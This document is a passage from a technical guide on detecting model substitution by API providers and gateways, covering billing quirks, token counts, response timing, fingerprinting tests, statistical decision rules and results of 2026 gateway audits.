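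Long conversations need another adjustment, because the fallback model can't use the first model's cache, and storing the conversation again costs more than reading it from a cache. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) describes a credit that removes most of this cost. Storing 20,000 tokens of earlier conversation for five minutes on Opus 4.8 would cost $0.125, but with the credit, Anthropic charges the cache-reading price of $0.01. AWS describes a similar credit for customers who use Claude through its Bedrock service.

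The credit also changes the usage record, where Anthropic moves the credited tokens from the count of tokens written to the cache to the count of tokens read from it. A customer who expects cached input to fall to zero when another model takes over would therefore miss the switch. The count reflects what Anthropic charged, so it would show cached tokens even though the fallback model had nothing stored. Fallbacks from Claude Haiku 5.5 don't receive the credit, so their records should still show the drop in cached tokens.

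### When one model's price looks like another's

A provider may sell the same model at several prices, and one of them may match a different model's standard price. These are Anthropic's prices per million tokens. The cached prices for fast mode, batch processing and US-only service are calculated from its published multipliers.

| Model and service | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
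| Fable 5, standard | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
| Opus 4.8, fast mode | $10 | $1.00 | $50 |
| Fable 5.2, standard | $8 | $0.20 | $40 |
| Opus 5.5, fast mode | $8 | $0.40 | $40 |
| Opus 5.5, standard | $4 | $0.20 | $20 |
| Fable 5.2, batch | $4 | $0.10 | $20 |
| Opus 4.8, standard | $5 | $0.50 | $25 |
| Opus 4.8, US only | $5.50 | $0.55 | $27.50 |

Standard Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 in fast mode have the same input and output prices, but the cached price is twice as high for Opus 5.5. The customer can work out the cached price by sending the same long prompt twice and comparing the charges. This doesn't work for Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which match on all three prices, so the customer would have to compare output speed or check which service the request asked for. Batch processing is easier to recognise because the customer submits the requests as a batch and collects the answers later.

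OpenAI's priority service has a similar effect because it multiplies the standard price. OpenAI lets customers separate usage totals by service tier, so they can avoid mixing priority and standard usage.

Ordinary cache discounts can be just as misleading. In a worked example from Anthropic, a session on Opus 5.5 uses 50,000 input and 15,000 output tokens, which cost $0.50. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the cost falls to $0.348. A customer who ignored the caching would calculate an input price of about $2.78 per million, between Opus 5.5's $4 and Sonnet 5.5's $2, and might conclude that Sonnet had answered some of the requests. The session also costs $0.08 an hour regardless of tokens, and this charge must be subtracted from the total before any calculation.

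For some models, the price per token depends on prompt length. Claude Haiku 5.5 costs five times as much per token when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, including cached tokens. The two workloads should both stay on the same side of that limit, because otherwise no single pair of prices would apply to both.

Some surcharges raise every price by the same percentage. Anthropic adds 10% for keeping the work in the United States and lists the same premium for regional service on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud. A gateway may add its own markup. Pika's *Claude Opus 5*, a reseller's price page, lists $5.25 for input and $26.25 for output, 5% above Anthropic's standard prices. The customer should compare the bill with the seller's price list, because every request would look slightly overpriced against the developer's.

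A few per cent is too small to obscure the fivefold difference between A and B, but it matters for models with similar prices. Opus 5.5 with the US surcharge and a 20% sales tax comes to $5.28 per million input tokens. That is closer to Opus 4.8's $5 than to Opus 5.5's $4, so the calculation should use the amount before tax.

The price list also has to be current. Anthropic launched Claude Sonnet 5 at $2 and $10 and planned to raise the prices to $3 and $15 on September 1, 2026, but cancelled the increase. A customer with an old copy of the page would have expected the higher prices in September and could have mistaken the correct bill for a sign of a switch to a cheaper model.

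### Matching charges to requests

A monthly invoice may combine all charges into one figure. When customers buy Claude through Amazon's or Microsoft's marketplace, Anthropic calculates the charge at its normal prices, converts it into units worth one cent each, and reports only the number of units to the marketplace. The marketplace bill has a single line covering input and output for all models. A negotiated discount appears as fewer units, so it looks the same as lower token use. Customers of the Amazon version can see a breakdown in Anthropic's console, which is better than the marketplace bill for recovering prices.

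OpenAI's dashboard uses Coordinated Universal Time, so a customer in California who compares a local day's log with a day's charges will also include some of the wrong requests. OpenAI says the dashboard can show usage by the minute, but not billing. The simplest solution is to give each workload its own API key, the code that identifies the customer's software, because OpenAI can break down costs by key. On services without that option, the customer can run the workloads on separate days and wait until the charges for both have arrived.

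With OpenAI's Scale Tier, an organisation pays in advance for a certain number of tokens per minute. A project that stays within the allowance can show heavy usage and no spending, because the subscription appears only in the organisation's accounts. Dividing the project's charge by its tokens would then give a price of zero, whichever model answered.

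## Combining the signals and reaching a judgement

A fast answer, a low token count and a small charge can each have a cause other than a switch to another model. To judge between the possible causes, the customer has to know what results each cause would produce and decide how to interpret them before seeing the actual results.

### Listing the rival explanations

The table shows what the most likely causes should do to each signal, provided that the provider reports its counts truthfully.

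| Cause | Prompt token count | Reasoning tokens | Timing | Price per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model answers | Differs by a percentage that varies with the kind of text, unless the models share a tokenizer | Usually differ | Output speed usually differs | Differs only if the provider charges the answering model's price |
| Lower reasoning effort | Same | Fewer | Earlier first token, same output speed | Same |
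| Changed system prompt | Differs by a fixed number, if the provider counts the text | May differ | Output speed about the same | Same |
| Safety filter, no switch | Same | Same | Later first token on some subjects, or a refusal | Same |
| Compressed (quantized) weights | Same | Similar | Faster output on easy and hard text alike | Same |
| Heavy load | Same | Same | Slower at busy hours | Same |

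A safety filter that sends the request to another model produces the pattern in the top row, but only on the subjects it covers. A filter can also cause a delay without switching models. OpenAI warns that some cybersecurity and biology requests need extra checks that can take longer, and it offers the user a retry with a faster model. A long wait on such a request is therefore weak evidence of which model answered, and the output speed and prompt count are more useful.

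In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) had to separate several of these causes. The method identifies models from one-word answers to requests such as "Name a bird", and a few endpoints on OpenRouter did not answer like the model they advertised. Parikh compared their billed input tokens with what other providers of the same model billed for the same messages. One endpoint billed 12 extra tokens on every message and another billed 79, regardless of message length, as expected if text was being added. An endpoint sold as Kimi K2.5 billed 19 extra tokens, but only 1 extra when the request included its own system prompt, so the provider was probably adding a default prompt when the customer sent none.

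With that prompt removed, the endpoint still answered like an older model, Kimi K2. Parikh then switched reasoning off at other providers of Kimi K2.5, and the three that returned usable answers also began to resemble Kimi K2. The odd endpoint had not been reasoning either, so that setting could explain the mismatch without any change of model.

A normal input count doesn't rule out text added to the prompt. In Parikh's tests, five models gave the correct date, which they could not have known from training, even though the bill covered only the tokens in the question.

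### Setting up the comparison

The best reference endpoint is usually the developer's own service, or a provider that the customer has fixed by name with fallbacks turned off. Default routing at a gateway is risky because it can send reference requests to the suspected endpoint. Parikh used default routing to build the original reference profiles and later estimated that about 17% of the answers in the profile for Mistral Small 3.2 came from an endpoint that failed the test. The mismatches remained when the analysis was repeated with fixed providers. The endpoint that failed was the developer's own API, so a second reference is useful even when the first seems authoritative.

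As with response times, the customer should send probes to the two services in random order over the same hours, so that load affects both alike. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, shuffled requests for a related reason. When a service's rate limit cut off some of the requests, the gaps were spread across all the tasks instead of eliminating one task entirely.

Settings need to match too. The protocol in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) keeps the prompts, decoding settings (such as temperature), streaming mode, tokenizer, request format and the region the client connects from the same. To compare timing and cost, the customer should also keep the reasoning effort and service tier the same.

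The customer should write down the decision rule before sending the first probe. Suppose the customer calls a response "B-like" when its text arrives faster than 90 tokens per second, and that in earlier trials this happened in 1% of responses from the reference endpoint and 95% of responses from B. The rule could then be to report a difference if at least 7 of 200 responses are B-like. If A answered everything, this would happen by chance in about 0.4% of tests. If 5% of requests were routed to B, the rule would detect the difference about 94% of the time, but at 2% only about 35%. The customer therefore knows in advance that a negative result won't exclude a small share.

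Without a fixed rule, a tester can easily keep searching the data until something looks wrong. Someone who checks twenty independent measures at the usual 5% threshold has a 64% chance of finding at least one spurious difference. The same problem arises when one person tests many services. Parikh tested 96 endpoints and corrected for the multiple tests, since a 5% threshold would flag about five endpoints even if all of them served the model they advertised.

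The number of requests should also be fixed in advance, because a customer who keeps sending probes until the result looks significant will eventually get such a result by chance. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026) follow this rule in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* Their system, IRIS, asks a service for random digits and looks for patterns characteristic of each model. It first runs a cheap trial on known models to work out how many requests it needs, then fixes that number and its thresholds before contacting the suspect service.

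Even the reference will not score perfectly on every check. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (2026), a classifier recognised the claimed model in 89% to 91% of responses from the baseline endpoints of several OpenAI models. A gateway that scored 88% on the same test would be close to normal, so the customer needs to know the reference's error rate before setting a threshold.

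### Routing that depends on content

A test with harmless prompts can run for weeks without triggering a safety fallback. If B answers only questions about toxicology, a thousand requests for a haiku will all go to A, and the estimated share routed to B will be zero.

In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) treat the chance of a switch as depending on the prompt, and possibly on earlier requests, rather than as a fixed share of requests. *KBF* adds the requested settings, the customer's account, the load and the time of day to these factors. A test only covers the conditions it samples, so the customer should include those that made them suspicious.

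For safety fallbacks, that means ordinary requests from the affected subjects. Anthropic lists virology, toxicology, drug design and molecular design among the biology topics that may fall back from Fable 5 and 5.1, and tells users who do routine cybersecurity work to expect high fallback rates. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* acknowledges that the model isn't yet usable for professional biology research. Legitimate work can therefore trigger a fallback. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* also warned that an automated detector might mistake work for a threat and send it to GPT-5.2, although OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic.

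The test doesn't require dangerous questions, and asking them could end it. OpenAI may temporarily revoke access to certain models when suspicious cybersecurity activity passes a threshold, and requests then return an error. A customer can take a modest number of real questions from their own work and pair each with a question of similar length on an unaffected subject, such as geology or contract law. The customer then sends both sets to both services. These invented results show the number of B-like responses.

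| | Affected subjects | Unaffected subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Suspect service | 30 of 100 | 1 of 100 |
| Reference endpoint | 2 of 100 | 1 of 100 |

At the reference endpoint, the subject alone changes the timing by one percentage point. The gap at the suspect service is 29 points, so about 28 points have some other cause, and routing by subject is the obvious candidate.

If the reference is the developer's own API, the same filter may block the prompt there. If a gateway then answers that prompt at B's speed, the gateway may have set up a fallback or chosen another model itself. In Anthropic's apps, the customer can turn off automatic switching, and Anthropic then pauses the conversation when it flags a message, which shows the customer which prompts trigger the filter.

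The 30% in the table applies only to the affected subjects. If those make up 2% of the customer's normal requests and the rest all go to A, about 0.6% of the customer's traffic is routed away from A. Averaging the two columns would give over 15%, a figure that reflects how the customer built the test.

### How many requests to send

If 5% of requests are routed to B, the probability that 59 independent requests all go to A is 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%. Sending 59 requests therefore gives a 95% chance of getting at least one answer from B. Reaching the same probability takes 29 requests if the share is 10% and 299 if it is 1%.

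Recognising an answer from the other model is harder than receiving one. Zhang and colleagues simulated gateways that mixed the answers of two commercial models. For a typical pair, IRIS needed roughly 64 requests to distinguish, with high reliability, an honest service from one where 5% of answers came from the other model. It needed 32 requests at 10%, 16 at 20% and 8 at 40%. Halving the share doubles the number of requests when the other model often gives answers that the claimed model almost never would. When the two models behave alike, no single answer is strong evidence of a switch, and halving the share roughly quadruples the number of requests.

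The same applies to timing. A small share of switched requests can show up after a few dozen requests if output speeds fall into two well-separated groups, but may take thousands if the groups overlap.

Each request counts as one observation, however long the answer. A 3,000-token answer gives a more precise measurement of speed than a 300-token one, but the router still chose a model only once. For this reason, *KBF* treats a request as a single observation even when it contains as many as ten questions. Requests within a conversation may not be independent either, because a service may keep using the same model once it has switched.

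Suppose 40 of 200 responses fall in B's timing cluster. The estimated share is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 15% to 26%. But if the 200 responses came from 20 conversations of ten turns each, and the model never changed within a conversation, the customer has only 20 independent observations, 4 of them in B's cluster. The interval then widens to about 8% to 42%. Starting a new conversation for every probe avoids this problem.

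The 20% also assumes that the timing cluster contains all of B's answers and none of A's. Zhang and colleagues correct for errors with a formula that works for any test:

routed share = (flagged share − false-flag rate) / (detection rate − false-flag rate)

If the test flags 95% of B's answers, 5% of A's and 20% of the answers being checked, B's estimated share of those answers is (0.20 − 0.05) / (0.95 − 0.05), or about 17%. The interval becomes about 11% to 23%, ignoring uncertainty in the two error rates. If the other model is unknown, so is its detection rate, but assuming a rate of 100% gives a lower limit for its share, here about 16%.

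### When most flags are wrong

A test with those error rates works badly on individual responses if switches are rare. Suppose B answers 100 of 10,000 requests. The test flags 95 of B's answers and 495 of A's 9,900, so only about 16% of the 590 flags are right.

Counting all the flagged requests helps only with a large sample. A service that never switches models would have 5% of its requests flagged, and this one has 5.9%. In 200 requests, that is a difference of about two flags, which is less than the variation expected from chance. The customer would need around 7,000 requests to detect the difference reliably.

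The same calculation applies to whole services. Bruckner's test compares the distribution of one-word answers with that of a trusted deployment. At the threshold where its two error rates are equal, it flags 7.3% of unchanged services and misses 7.3% of switched ones. If only one service in a hundred had switched models, about one flag in nine would be correct. A flag is therefore a reason to run another test, preferably on a signal that fails for different reasons.

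### Checking token counts against time

A false token count can look normal on its own, but a customer can detect it by comparing it with the response time. Suppose the usage record lists 600 reasoning tokens, A's usual number, but the first visible token arrives after about 1.2 seconds. B needs about 0.4 seconds to start, which leaves 0.83 seconds for reasoning when calculated from the unrounded times. Generating 600 tokens in that time would require about 720 tokens per second, twelve times A's speed and six times B's.

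The choice of start-up time hardly matters. With A's start-up time of 0.8 seconds, the implied speed rises to nearly 1,400. Even with no start-up time, it would be nearly 490.

This check is useful because most ordinary faults lower the implied speed. Load, queues, a slow network and safety checks all lengthen the wait, so they cannot explain a speed that is too high. However, a high speed can have innocent explanations. A model may run several lines of reasoning at the same time, which can produce more tokens in total than one line could, or it may show some text before it has finished reasoning. The customer can test for both by making the same calculation on the reference endpoint.

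An impossible speed suggests that the reported token count is false, but it doesn't identify the model. Model A could generate only 26 reasoning tokens and show its first word after 1.23 seconds, and the provider could then report 600 reasoning tokens. The speed of the visible text would help to identify the model, because A would write it at 60 tokens per second and B at 120.

### Why agreement between signals can mislead

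In this example, the provider would charge for 600 reasoning tokens because it reported 600, so the bill would match the false count without supporting it. The bill provides separate information about the price per token, but not about how many tokens the model generated.

The signals can also all move together without a switch, as they do when A reasons only briefly. Suppose a low token count, an early first word and a low charge each occur in 5% of A's answers. If short reasoning causes all three, they occur together in one answer in 20, rather than the one in 8,000 that multiplying the probabilities would suggest.

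Prompt token count, output speed and price per token are a better combination because they depend on different things, namely the tokenizer, the speed of the model and hardware, and the price list. Reasoning length doesn't directly affect any of them. They still aren't fully independent, since the provider reports the token count and sets the charge, and a provider willing to falsify one could falsify both.

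Adding a separate signal makes the flags much more reliable. If a second test has the same error rates as the first but its errors are unrelated, applying it to the 590 flags from the test on 10,000 requests keeps about 90 of the 95 correct flags and only 25 of the 495 false ones, so 78% of the remaining flags are right. If the second test just measures short reasoning in another way, it may keep nearly all the false flags, and the share that are right stays near 16%.

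### What tests of the answers add

Tests based on what the model writes complement the side channels well because they don't depend on the provider's clock, counts or prices. Their main weakness is that settings chosen by an honest provider can also change what the model writes.

The rank-based uniformity test from Zhu and colleagues requires a local copy of the claimed model, so it works only when the developer has published the weights. The customer sends 100 ordinary prompts to the service once each and generates 100 answers per prompt on the local copy. The customer then uses the local copy to score every answer by how high its words rank among the model's possible choices, and finds the position of the service's score among the 100 local scores for the same prompt. If both models are the same, these positions should be spread evenly from lowest to highest, and a statistical test measures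 any unevenness.

Zhu and colleagues averaged the detection rate across all routed shares from 0% to 100%. The average was 39% to 64% when the other model was a copy compressed to 4 bits, but only 5% to 13% at 8 bits, which is too low to be useful. It was 86% to 90% for hidden prompts designed to remove a model's safety limits. The test was also less affected by formatting quirks than one that compares texts character by character. When one provider left out the space at the start of each answer, the character-by-character test reported a difference every time.

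*API-TAIL*, which allows for honest providers using different settings, also needs a local copy to measure how surprising each answer is. Changing the temperature tends to shift the surprise of all the answers together, so the method first finds the temperature that brings the average back to normal. It then counts the answers that are still more than three standard deviations too surprising. To set the threshold, TokenRhythm generated answers from the local copy under 16 to 19 honest configurations and used the most lenient limit any of them required.

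On 26 ordinary honest endpoints, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests and 10% routed to another model, the test detected that model at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. When the answers were long, it almost never detected the previous release of the same model on the developer's own platform. An endpoint that openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of tests with short answers and 99% with long ones, so even this test can give a false alarm when a provider adds instructions.

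TokenRhythm also calibrated an adapted version of the rank-based test to tolerate the same honest settings. The adapted test then detected none of the 10% substitutions with 200 requests. The comparison wasn't independent, but the result fits the general problem that a threshold loose enough to pass every honest configuration can also miss a small routed share.

*KBF* needs no local copy of the model, so it works on closed models such as Claude and GPT. It uses questions about obscure numerical facts at the edge of the reference model's knowledge. The reference model answers these consistently, sometimes with the same wrong number each time, while other models tend to give different numbers. The test measures how often the reference model's answers differ from its own earlier ones. This rate was 4.3% over 681 questions for Claude Opus 4.6. The test then flags a service if its answers differ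 from the reference model's significantly more often than an upper limit for that rate.

In trials on 16 models, *KBF* detected all 155 substitutions that might save a provider money or trouble, with no false alarms in 16 tests of honest service. With so few tests, a true false-alarm rate as high as 17% could produce the same result. A later round with newer models added 28 tests without a false alarm, which lowers that limit to about 7% if the tests were independent. Substitution was harder to detect when only some requests went to another model. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the test reached 95% detection when 15% to 34% of requests went to budget models, or 22% to 55% to models in the same class as the original.

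A customer could detect smaller shares than these from timing if A and B write at clearly different speeds. If B is a quantized copy of A, the customer could find a difference in timing but no evidence in the answers for or against a switch.

### Wording the conclusion

A claim that the model was switched should be no stronger than the evidence. *KBF* describes its flags as signs of inconsistency with the reference, without attributing them to a particular cause. Parikh concluded that an endpoint sold as Llama 4 Maverick was serving Gemma 4, but only because its answers, its billed token counts and its own statements about its identity all supported that conclusion. Parikh called the Kimi K2.5 case a likely difference in configuration and left two other cases unresolved.

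A customer testing for model B could use similar grades.

| Result | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| No B-like responses in 200 requests | "We found no sign of B. If our test recognises B reliably, its share of requests like these was probably below 2%." |
| One signal differs from the reference | "This service writes faster than the reference. We have not established why." |
| Several signals differ, but more than one cause fits | "The results are consistent with another model, but also with lower reasoning effort." |
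| Separate signals fit B on different days, and the other causes don't fit | "Another model, probably B, answered about 20% of these requests (95% interval 15% to 26%)." |
| The provider confirms the switch, or its logs show it | "B answered these requests." |

The description "requests like these" should specify the subjects, dates, region and settings, since a result for toxicology questions in October may not hold for contract law in November. None of these sentences amounts to an accusation of substitution, which would also require checking what the provider had told the customer, in its documentation and in the responses themselves, when the requests were sent. Even then, a misconfigured gateway can serve the wrong model by accident, so a claim of deliberate deception needs evidence from inside the company.

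## What audits of commercial gateways found

Two 2026 audits of commercial gateways recorded response times, token counts or charges, and also tested the content of the answers to estimate which model had written them. The two kinds of evidence often conflicted. Some services with suspicious answers had ordinary timing and a correct bill, and others had normal answers but suspicious timing or bills.

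### How GateScope tests a gateway

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, a paper for the 2026 Internet Measurement Conference, describes GateScope, a testing system. The researchers used it on 10 commercial gateways, which they identify only by a few letters, such as b\*ie.

GateScope has 55 probes: 15 competition mathematics problems, 10 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, 15 questions about recent events and 15 about geography. Each probe asks for numbered reasoning steps and a final answer in a fixed format. Software then records features such as whether the answer is correct, how many steps it has, how long they are and whether the format is right. For each of 24 models, GateScope trained a classifier on responses bought from the developer. A gateway's identity score is the share of its responses that the classifier accepts as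 coming from the named model. Each gateway received every probe five times per model, giving 275 responses per model.

GateScope sends the same probe repeatedly and calculates the coefficient of variation, the spread of the response times relative to their mean. A mixture of models should raise it, but load, routing and the network can raise it too, so the researchers call latency "a supporting signal" and don't infer a switch from it. They also measured from a single location, and their times include up to 15 retries, so a gateway that often fails will look erratic even if it always uses the right model. An earlier manuscript interpreted the variation at b\*ie as a sign that it may switch between models, but the published version says that latency alone can't determine the cause.

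The billing test uses a separate workload, a 25-turn conversation repeated five times. The researchers apply the charge formula to the gateway's own prices and reported token counts, then compare the result with what the gateway charged.

### GPT-4o at ten gateways

The table lists the GPT-4o results from lowest to highest identity score. The timing column gives the coefficient of variation on the mathematics probes.

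| Service | Identity score | Timing variation | Cached share of input | Output tokens | Expected charge | Actual charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official | 98.2% | 0.63 | 48.7% | 201,060 | $2.27 | $2.27 |
| b\*ie | 46.9% | 1.10 | 15.7% | 208,578 | $2.35 | $2.35 |
| a\*yi | 62.2% | 0.68 | 4.2% | 203,346 | $2.30 | $2.30 |
| ui\*pi | 76.0% | 0.66 | 12.8% | 217,790 | $2.36 | $2.36 |
| un\*pi | 82.2% | 0.60 | 19.3% | 204,763 | $2.27 | $2.27 |
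| o\*ub | 86.2% | 0.57 | 32.5% | 365,097 | $8.50 | $8.50 |
| a\*ix | 88.0% | 0.25 | 34.7% | 196,651 | $6.07 | $6.53 |
| o\*ey | 90.2% | 0.50 | 0.0% | 213,446 | $6.81 | $11.09 |
| l\*ub | 90.9% | 0.58 | 18.2% | 201,749 | $2.32 | $2.32 |
| o\*er | 93.1% | 0.92 | 32.8% | 199,124 | $2.30 | $2.30 |
| z\*ng | 95.3% | 0.42 | 23.5% | 226,935 | $10.14 | $10.14 |

The gateway b\*ie has both the lowest identity score and the most variable timing, so the two measures agree. If the classifier wrongly rejects 1.8% of genuine answers, as it did at the official service, and only a model switch lowered the score, then another model wrote at least 52% of b\*ie's answers. The bill still matches b\*ie's price list exactly, as it would if the gateway charged GPT-4o's price no matter which model answered.

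Response time does not reveal a switch at a\*yi, although on the same assumptions at least 37% of its answers came from another model. Its timing coefficient is only slightly above the official one, its output count is within about 1% and its bill is correct. The rest of the usage record looks less normal, with only 4.2% of input coming from a cache and four different system fingerprints where the official service returned one. Neither is conclusive. At o\*ey nothing came from a cache, although its identity score was 90.2%, and a gateway that spreads one customer's requests over several accounts could miss the cache without changing the model.

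At o\*er, the answers look like GPT-4o's but the timing is erratic. Its score is five points below the official service's, so it may be sending a small share of requests to another model. But its median response time on the mathematics probes was 9.6 seconds, compared with 5.6 at the official service, and switching models for one answer in twenty would hardly move the median that far. A slow or overloaded gateway is a simpler explanation.

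The charges were even weaker evidence of identity. z\*ng charged $10.14 for a workload that cost $2.27 at the official service, yet it had the highest identity score of the ten gateways. It reported only 13% more output tokens, so most of the difference came from its published prices. o\*ey charged 62.8% more than its own price list implied, which would give a customer good reason to complain, but its identity score was also fairly high, so the overcharge is poor evidence of a switch.

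o\*ub reported 82% more output tokens than the official service and still passed the billing test, because that test takes the gateway's count as given. Its answers may have been longer, or it may have counted tokens that no model generated. GPT-4o doesn't produce hidden reasoning, so anyone with the text of the answers could run them through the tokenizer and find out. The researchers say they computed token use locally, but the published table lists only one count for each gateway.

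Three of the ten gateways have identity scores below 80%, an arbitrary cut-off for suspicion. Flagging gateways whose coefficient is well above the official one catches one of these three and wrongly adds o\*er. Flagging those with a gap between the expected and actual charge catches none of the three and flags a\*ix and o\*ey instead. Ten gateways is a small sample, but the coefficient also missed a suspicious gateway on GPT-5. o\*ub's identity score for that model was 34.9%, yet its coefficient on mathematics was 0.59, slightly below the official 0.65.

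### How far to trust the identity scores

These results are misses and false alarms only if the identity score is right, and that score is an estimate. The classifier recognised 94.5% of GPT-4o's answers in labelled test responses from the official services. The features it relies on can also change even when the model has not been switched. A gateway that cut answers short would break the required format and remove the final answer, and an added system prompt could change the number and length of the steps.

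Comparing scores across models helps to separate these causes. b\*ie scored between 13% and 63% on all 14 models for which the paper gives a result, which a single fault affecting the whole gateway, such as truncation, could explain. a\*yi scored 82% to 91% on 16 of its 23 models but only 41% to 71% on the other seven, which include GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A fault in the gateway's general settings would be unlikely to affect only those seven. The evidence for a switch is therefore stronger at a\*yi, the gateway whose response times showed no sign of one, than its middling GPT-4o score suggests.

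It is uncertain which error rate applies to the gateway scores. According to the paper, the gateway audits used a reduced set of 12 probes per model, on which the classifier recognised every GPT-4o answer. Sending 12 probes five times would give 60 responses, but the published percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 275, the total for all 55 probes sent five times. For example, b\*ie's 46.9% is 129 out of 275.

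### An unexplained pattern in the latency table

GateScope's latency results have a more serious problem. For each model and type of question, the ratio of the slowest response time to the fastest is almost identical at every gateway. These are the ratios for mathematics.

| Model | Fastest and slowest, official service | Ratio, official service | Ratio at the gateways |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.67 s and 121.84 s | 45.6 | 45.5 to 45.8 (10 gateways) |
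| GPT-5 | 10.49 s and 1,694.79 s | 161.6 | 161.5 to 161.6 (9 gateways) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23.96 s and 506.38 s | 21.1 | 21.1 (4 gateways) |
| GPT-4o mini | 2.71 s and 38.97 s | 14.4 | 14.4 (10 gateways) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 8.64 s and 77.07 s | 8.9 | 8.9 (5 gateways) |

The same pattern appears in the other question types. On GPQA, the ratio for GPT-4o is between 9.0 and 9.1 at all ten companies and the official service. Independent measurements would be very unlikely to agree this closely, because the slowest of many responses usually depends on a single accident, such as a retry or a busy moment, and the resulting delays would not be proportional across all these services.

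On mathematics, b\*ie's fastest, median, 90th percentile, 99th percentile and slowest response times are all 2.24 times the official figures. On the geography questions, a\*yi, l\*ub and un\*pi match the official service to the hundredth of a second on all five measures, and their coefficients of variation are identical too.

The coefficients of variation are hard to reconcile with the response times, which look like one set of times multiplied by a different factor for each gateway and question type. Such scaling would leave the coefficient unchanged, but b\*ie's is 1.10 against the official 0.63. The researchers define the coefficient for repeats of a single probe, while the fastest and slowest times cover all the probes, so one can change without the other. Still, it is hard to see how individual probes could become so much more erratic without altering the overall distribution. On mathematics,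 the coefficients also rank the eleven services in the same order as their median times.

The earlier manuscript has the same pattern, and neither it nor the paper describes any rescaling. The cause could be a data-processing error or an adjustment left out of the description, and the tables aren't enough to tell which. The individual response times, which could be checked in the researchers' public GitHub repository, would determine the cause. Until someone checks them, the timing at b\*ie, a\*yi and o\*er is better treated as an example of how the signals can disagree than as a measure of how often they do.

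The token counts from the billing test are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of it. If every turn resends the whole conversation, as the paper describes, an answer from the second turn counts as input in each of the 23 later turns, so total input should be several times total output. At the official service, however, input was 139,025 tokens and output was 201,060. This doesn't explain why o\*ub's output count was so much higher than the others', but it is another reason to want the original records.

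### Twenty-four endpoints compared with official ones

In the other audit, *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied what they call shadow APIs. These services resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini in regions where the developers don't offer it, without documenting where the answers come from. They found 17 such services in the code of 187 academic papers. They tested three of them, labelled A, E and H, in depth between September and December 2025, with eight models on each.

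The audit used LLMmap to identify the model at each endpoint. LLMmap sends prepared questions and finds the known model whose answers are closest. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%), the closest match was not the advertised model. At three more, the closest match was the advertised model, but the answers were noticeably further from the reference than the official service's answers.

For timing and token counts, Zhang and colleagues divided the standard deviation at each endpoint by that of the official service. They did this separately for two benchmarks, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and GPQA, and so had 48 comparisons for each signal. A ratio of 1 means the endpoint varies as much as the official service.

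| Ratio to the official service | Response time | Token count |
|---|---|---|
| Above 2 | 17 of 48 (35.42%) | 10 of 48 (20.83%) |
| Below 0.8 | 6 of 48 (12.5%) | 10 of 48 (20.83%) |

Unlike GateScope's coefficient of variation, this ratio can be high because a service is consistently slow. An endpoint that took exactly twice as long over every answer would have a ratio of 2, but its coefficient of variation would be unchanged.

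Low ratios also need an explanation, but an observer who looks only for instability will miss them. Eight of the ten low token ratios came from GPT models on AIME. The researchers suggest that the services may have cut answers short or capped their length. A substitute that reasons less could have the same effect. GPT-5 at service A, for example, failed the fingerprint test, and on AIME its response times and token counts varied only about a third as much as the official ones.

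### Timing flags and failed fingerprints

The published tables let readers check whether unstable timing predicted a failed fingerprint test. An endpoint counts as unstable here if its response-time ratio exceeded 2 on either benchmark, the threshold the researchers use in their summary of the evidence.

| | Failed the fingerprint test | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unstable timing | 6 | 6 |
| Timing within the limit | 5 | 7 |

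Timing was unstable at 6 of the 11 endpoints that failed and 6 of the 13 that passed, a difference too small to be meaningful with so few endpoints. If the three endpoints that had the right model but gave distant answers also count as failures, timing was unstable at half of each group (7 of 14 and 5 of 10).

The timing flag did follow the advertised model's family. It marked 12 of the 15 Gemini and DeepSeek endpoints and none of the nine GPT endpoints, five of which had failed the fingerprint test. The researchers think the supply chains behind the non-OpenAI models may be less stable. A customer who relied on this flag would have suspected nearly every Gemini endpoint and missed every mismatch among the GPT models.

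The clearest false alarm involved Gemini 2.5 Pro. It passed the fingerprint test at all three services, and a separate statistical test on AIME found no difference between their answers and the official ones. Yet their response times on AIME varied more than the official ones, by a factor of 2.5 at A, 4.0 at E and 4.7 at H. Token counts at H varied about as much as the official counts, so answer length can't account for the extra variation in timing there. Queues, retries or changes of route are more likely causes.

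Side channels sometimes cast doubt on the fingerprint. LLMmap matched GPT-5 at service E to GLM-4-9B, a small open model. But the endpoint's token counts on AIME varied almost exactly as much as GPT-5's, and its accuracy on that test was close to the official service's. GPT-5's accuracy fell by only 2 to 8 percentage points at A and E, and the researchers acknowledge that a model as small as GLM-4-9B would be expected to cause a much larger drop. The match was also distant, at 23.5 on LLMmap's scale, compared with 13.1 for the official GPT-5. The endpoint probably differed from the official service in some way, but it is unlikely to have been running GLM-4-9B.

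Token use also suggests that E may have run GPT-5 with less reasoning effort. In an earlier exploratory run on GPQA, GPT-5's tokens at E would have cost $5.35 at official prices, compared with $14.84 for the official service. At H, where GPT-5 passed the fingerprint test, the figure was $7.77, so low token use didn't separate the failures from the passes either. The researchers report these totals only as background and don't base their main conclusions on them.

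In four of the 11 failures, the endpoint matched a larger or newer model than the one sold. GPT-4o mini at A matched GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini at H matched GPT-5, and Gemini 2.0 Flash at both A and E matched Gemini 2.5 Flash. A provider would seldom save money by making these substitutions. It might have stopped offering an old model and redirected its name to a newer one, or LLMmap might have confused close relatives. In a test with known models, LLMmap wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions, but that test covered only six endpoints and didn't check whether LLMmap confuses a GPT model with its mini version.

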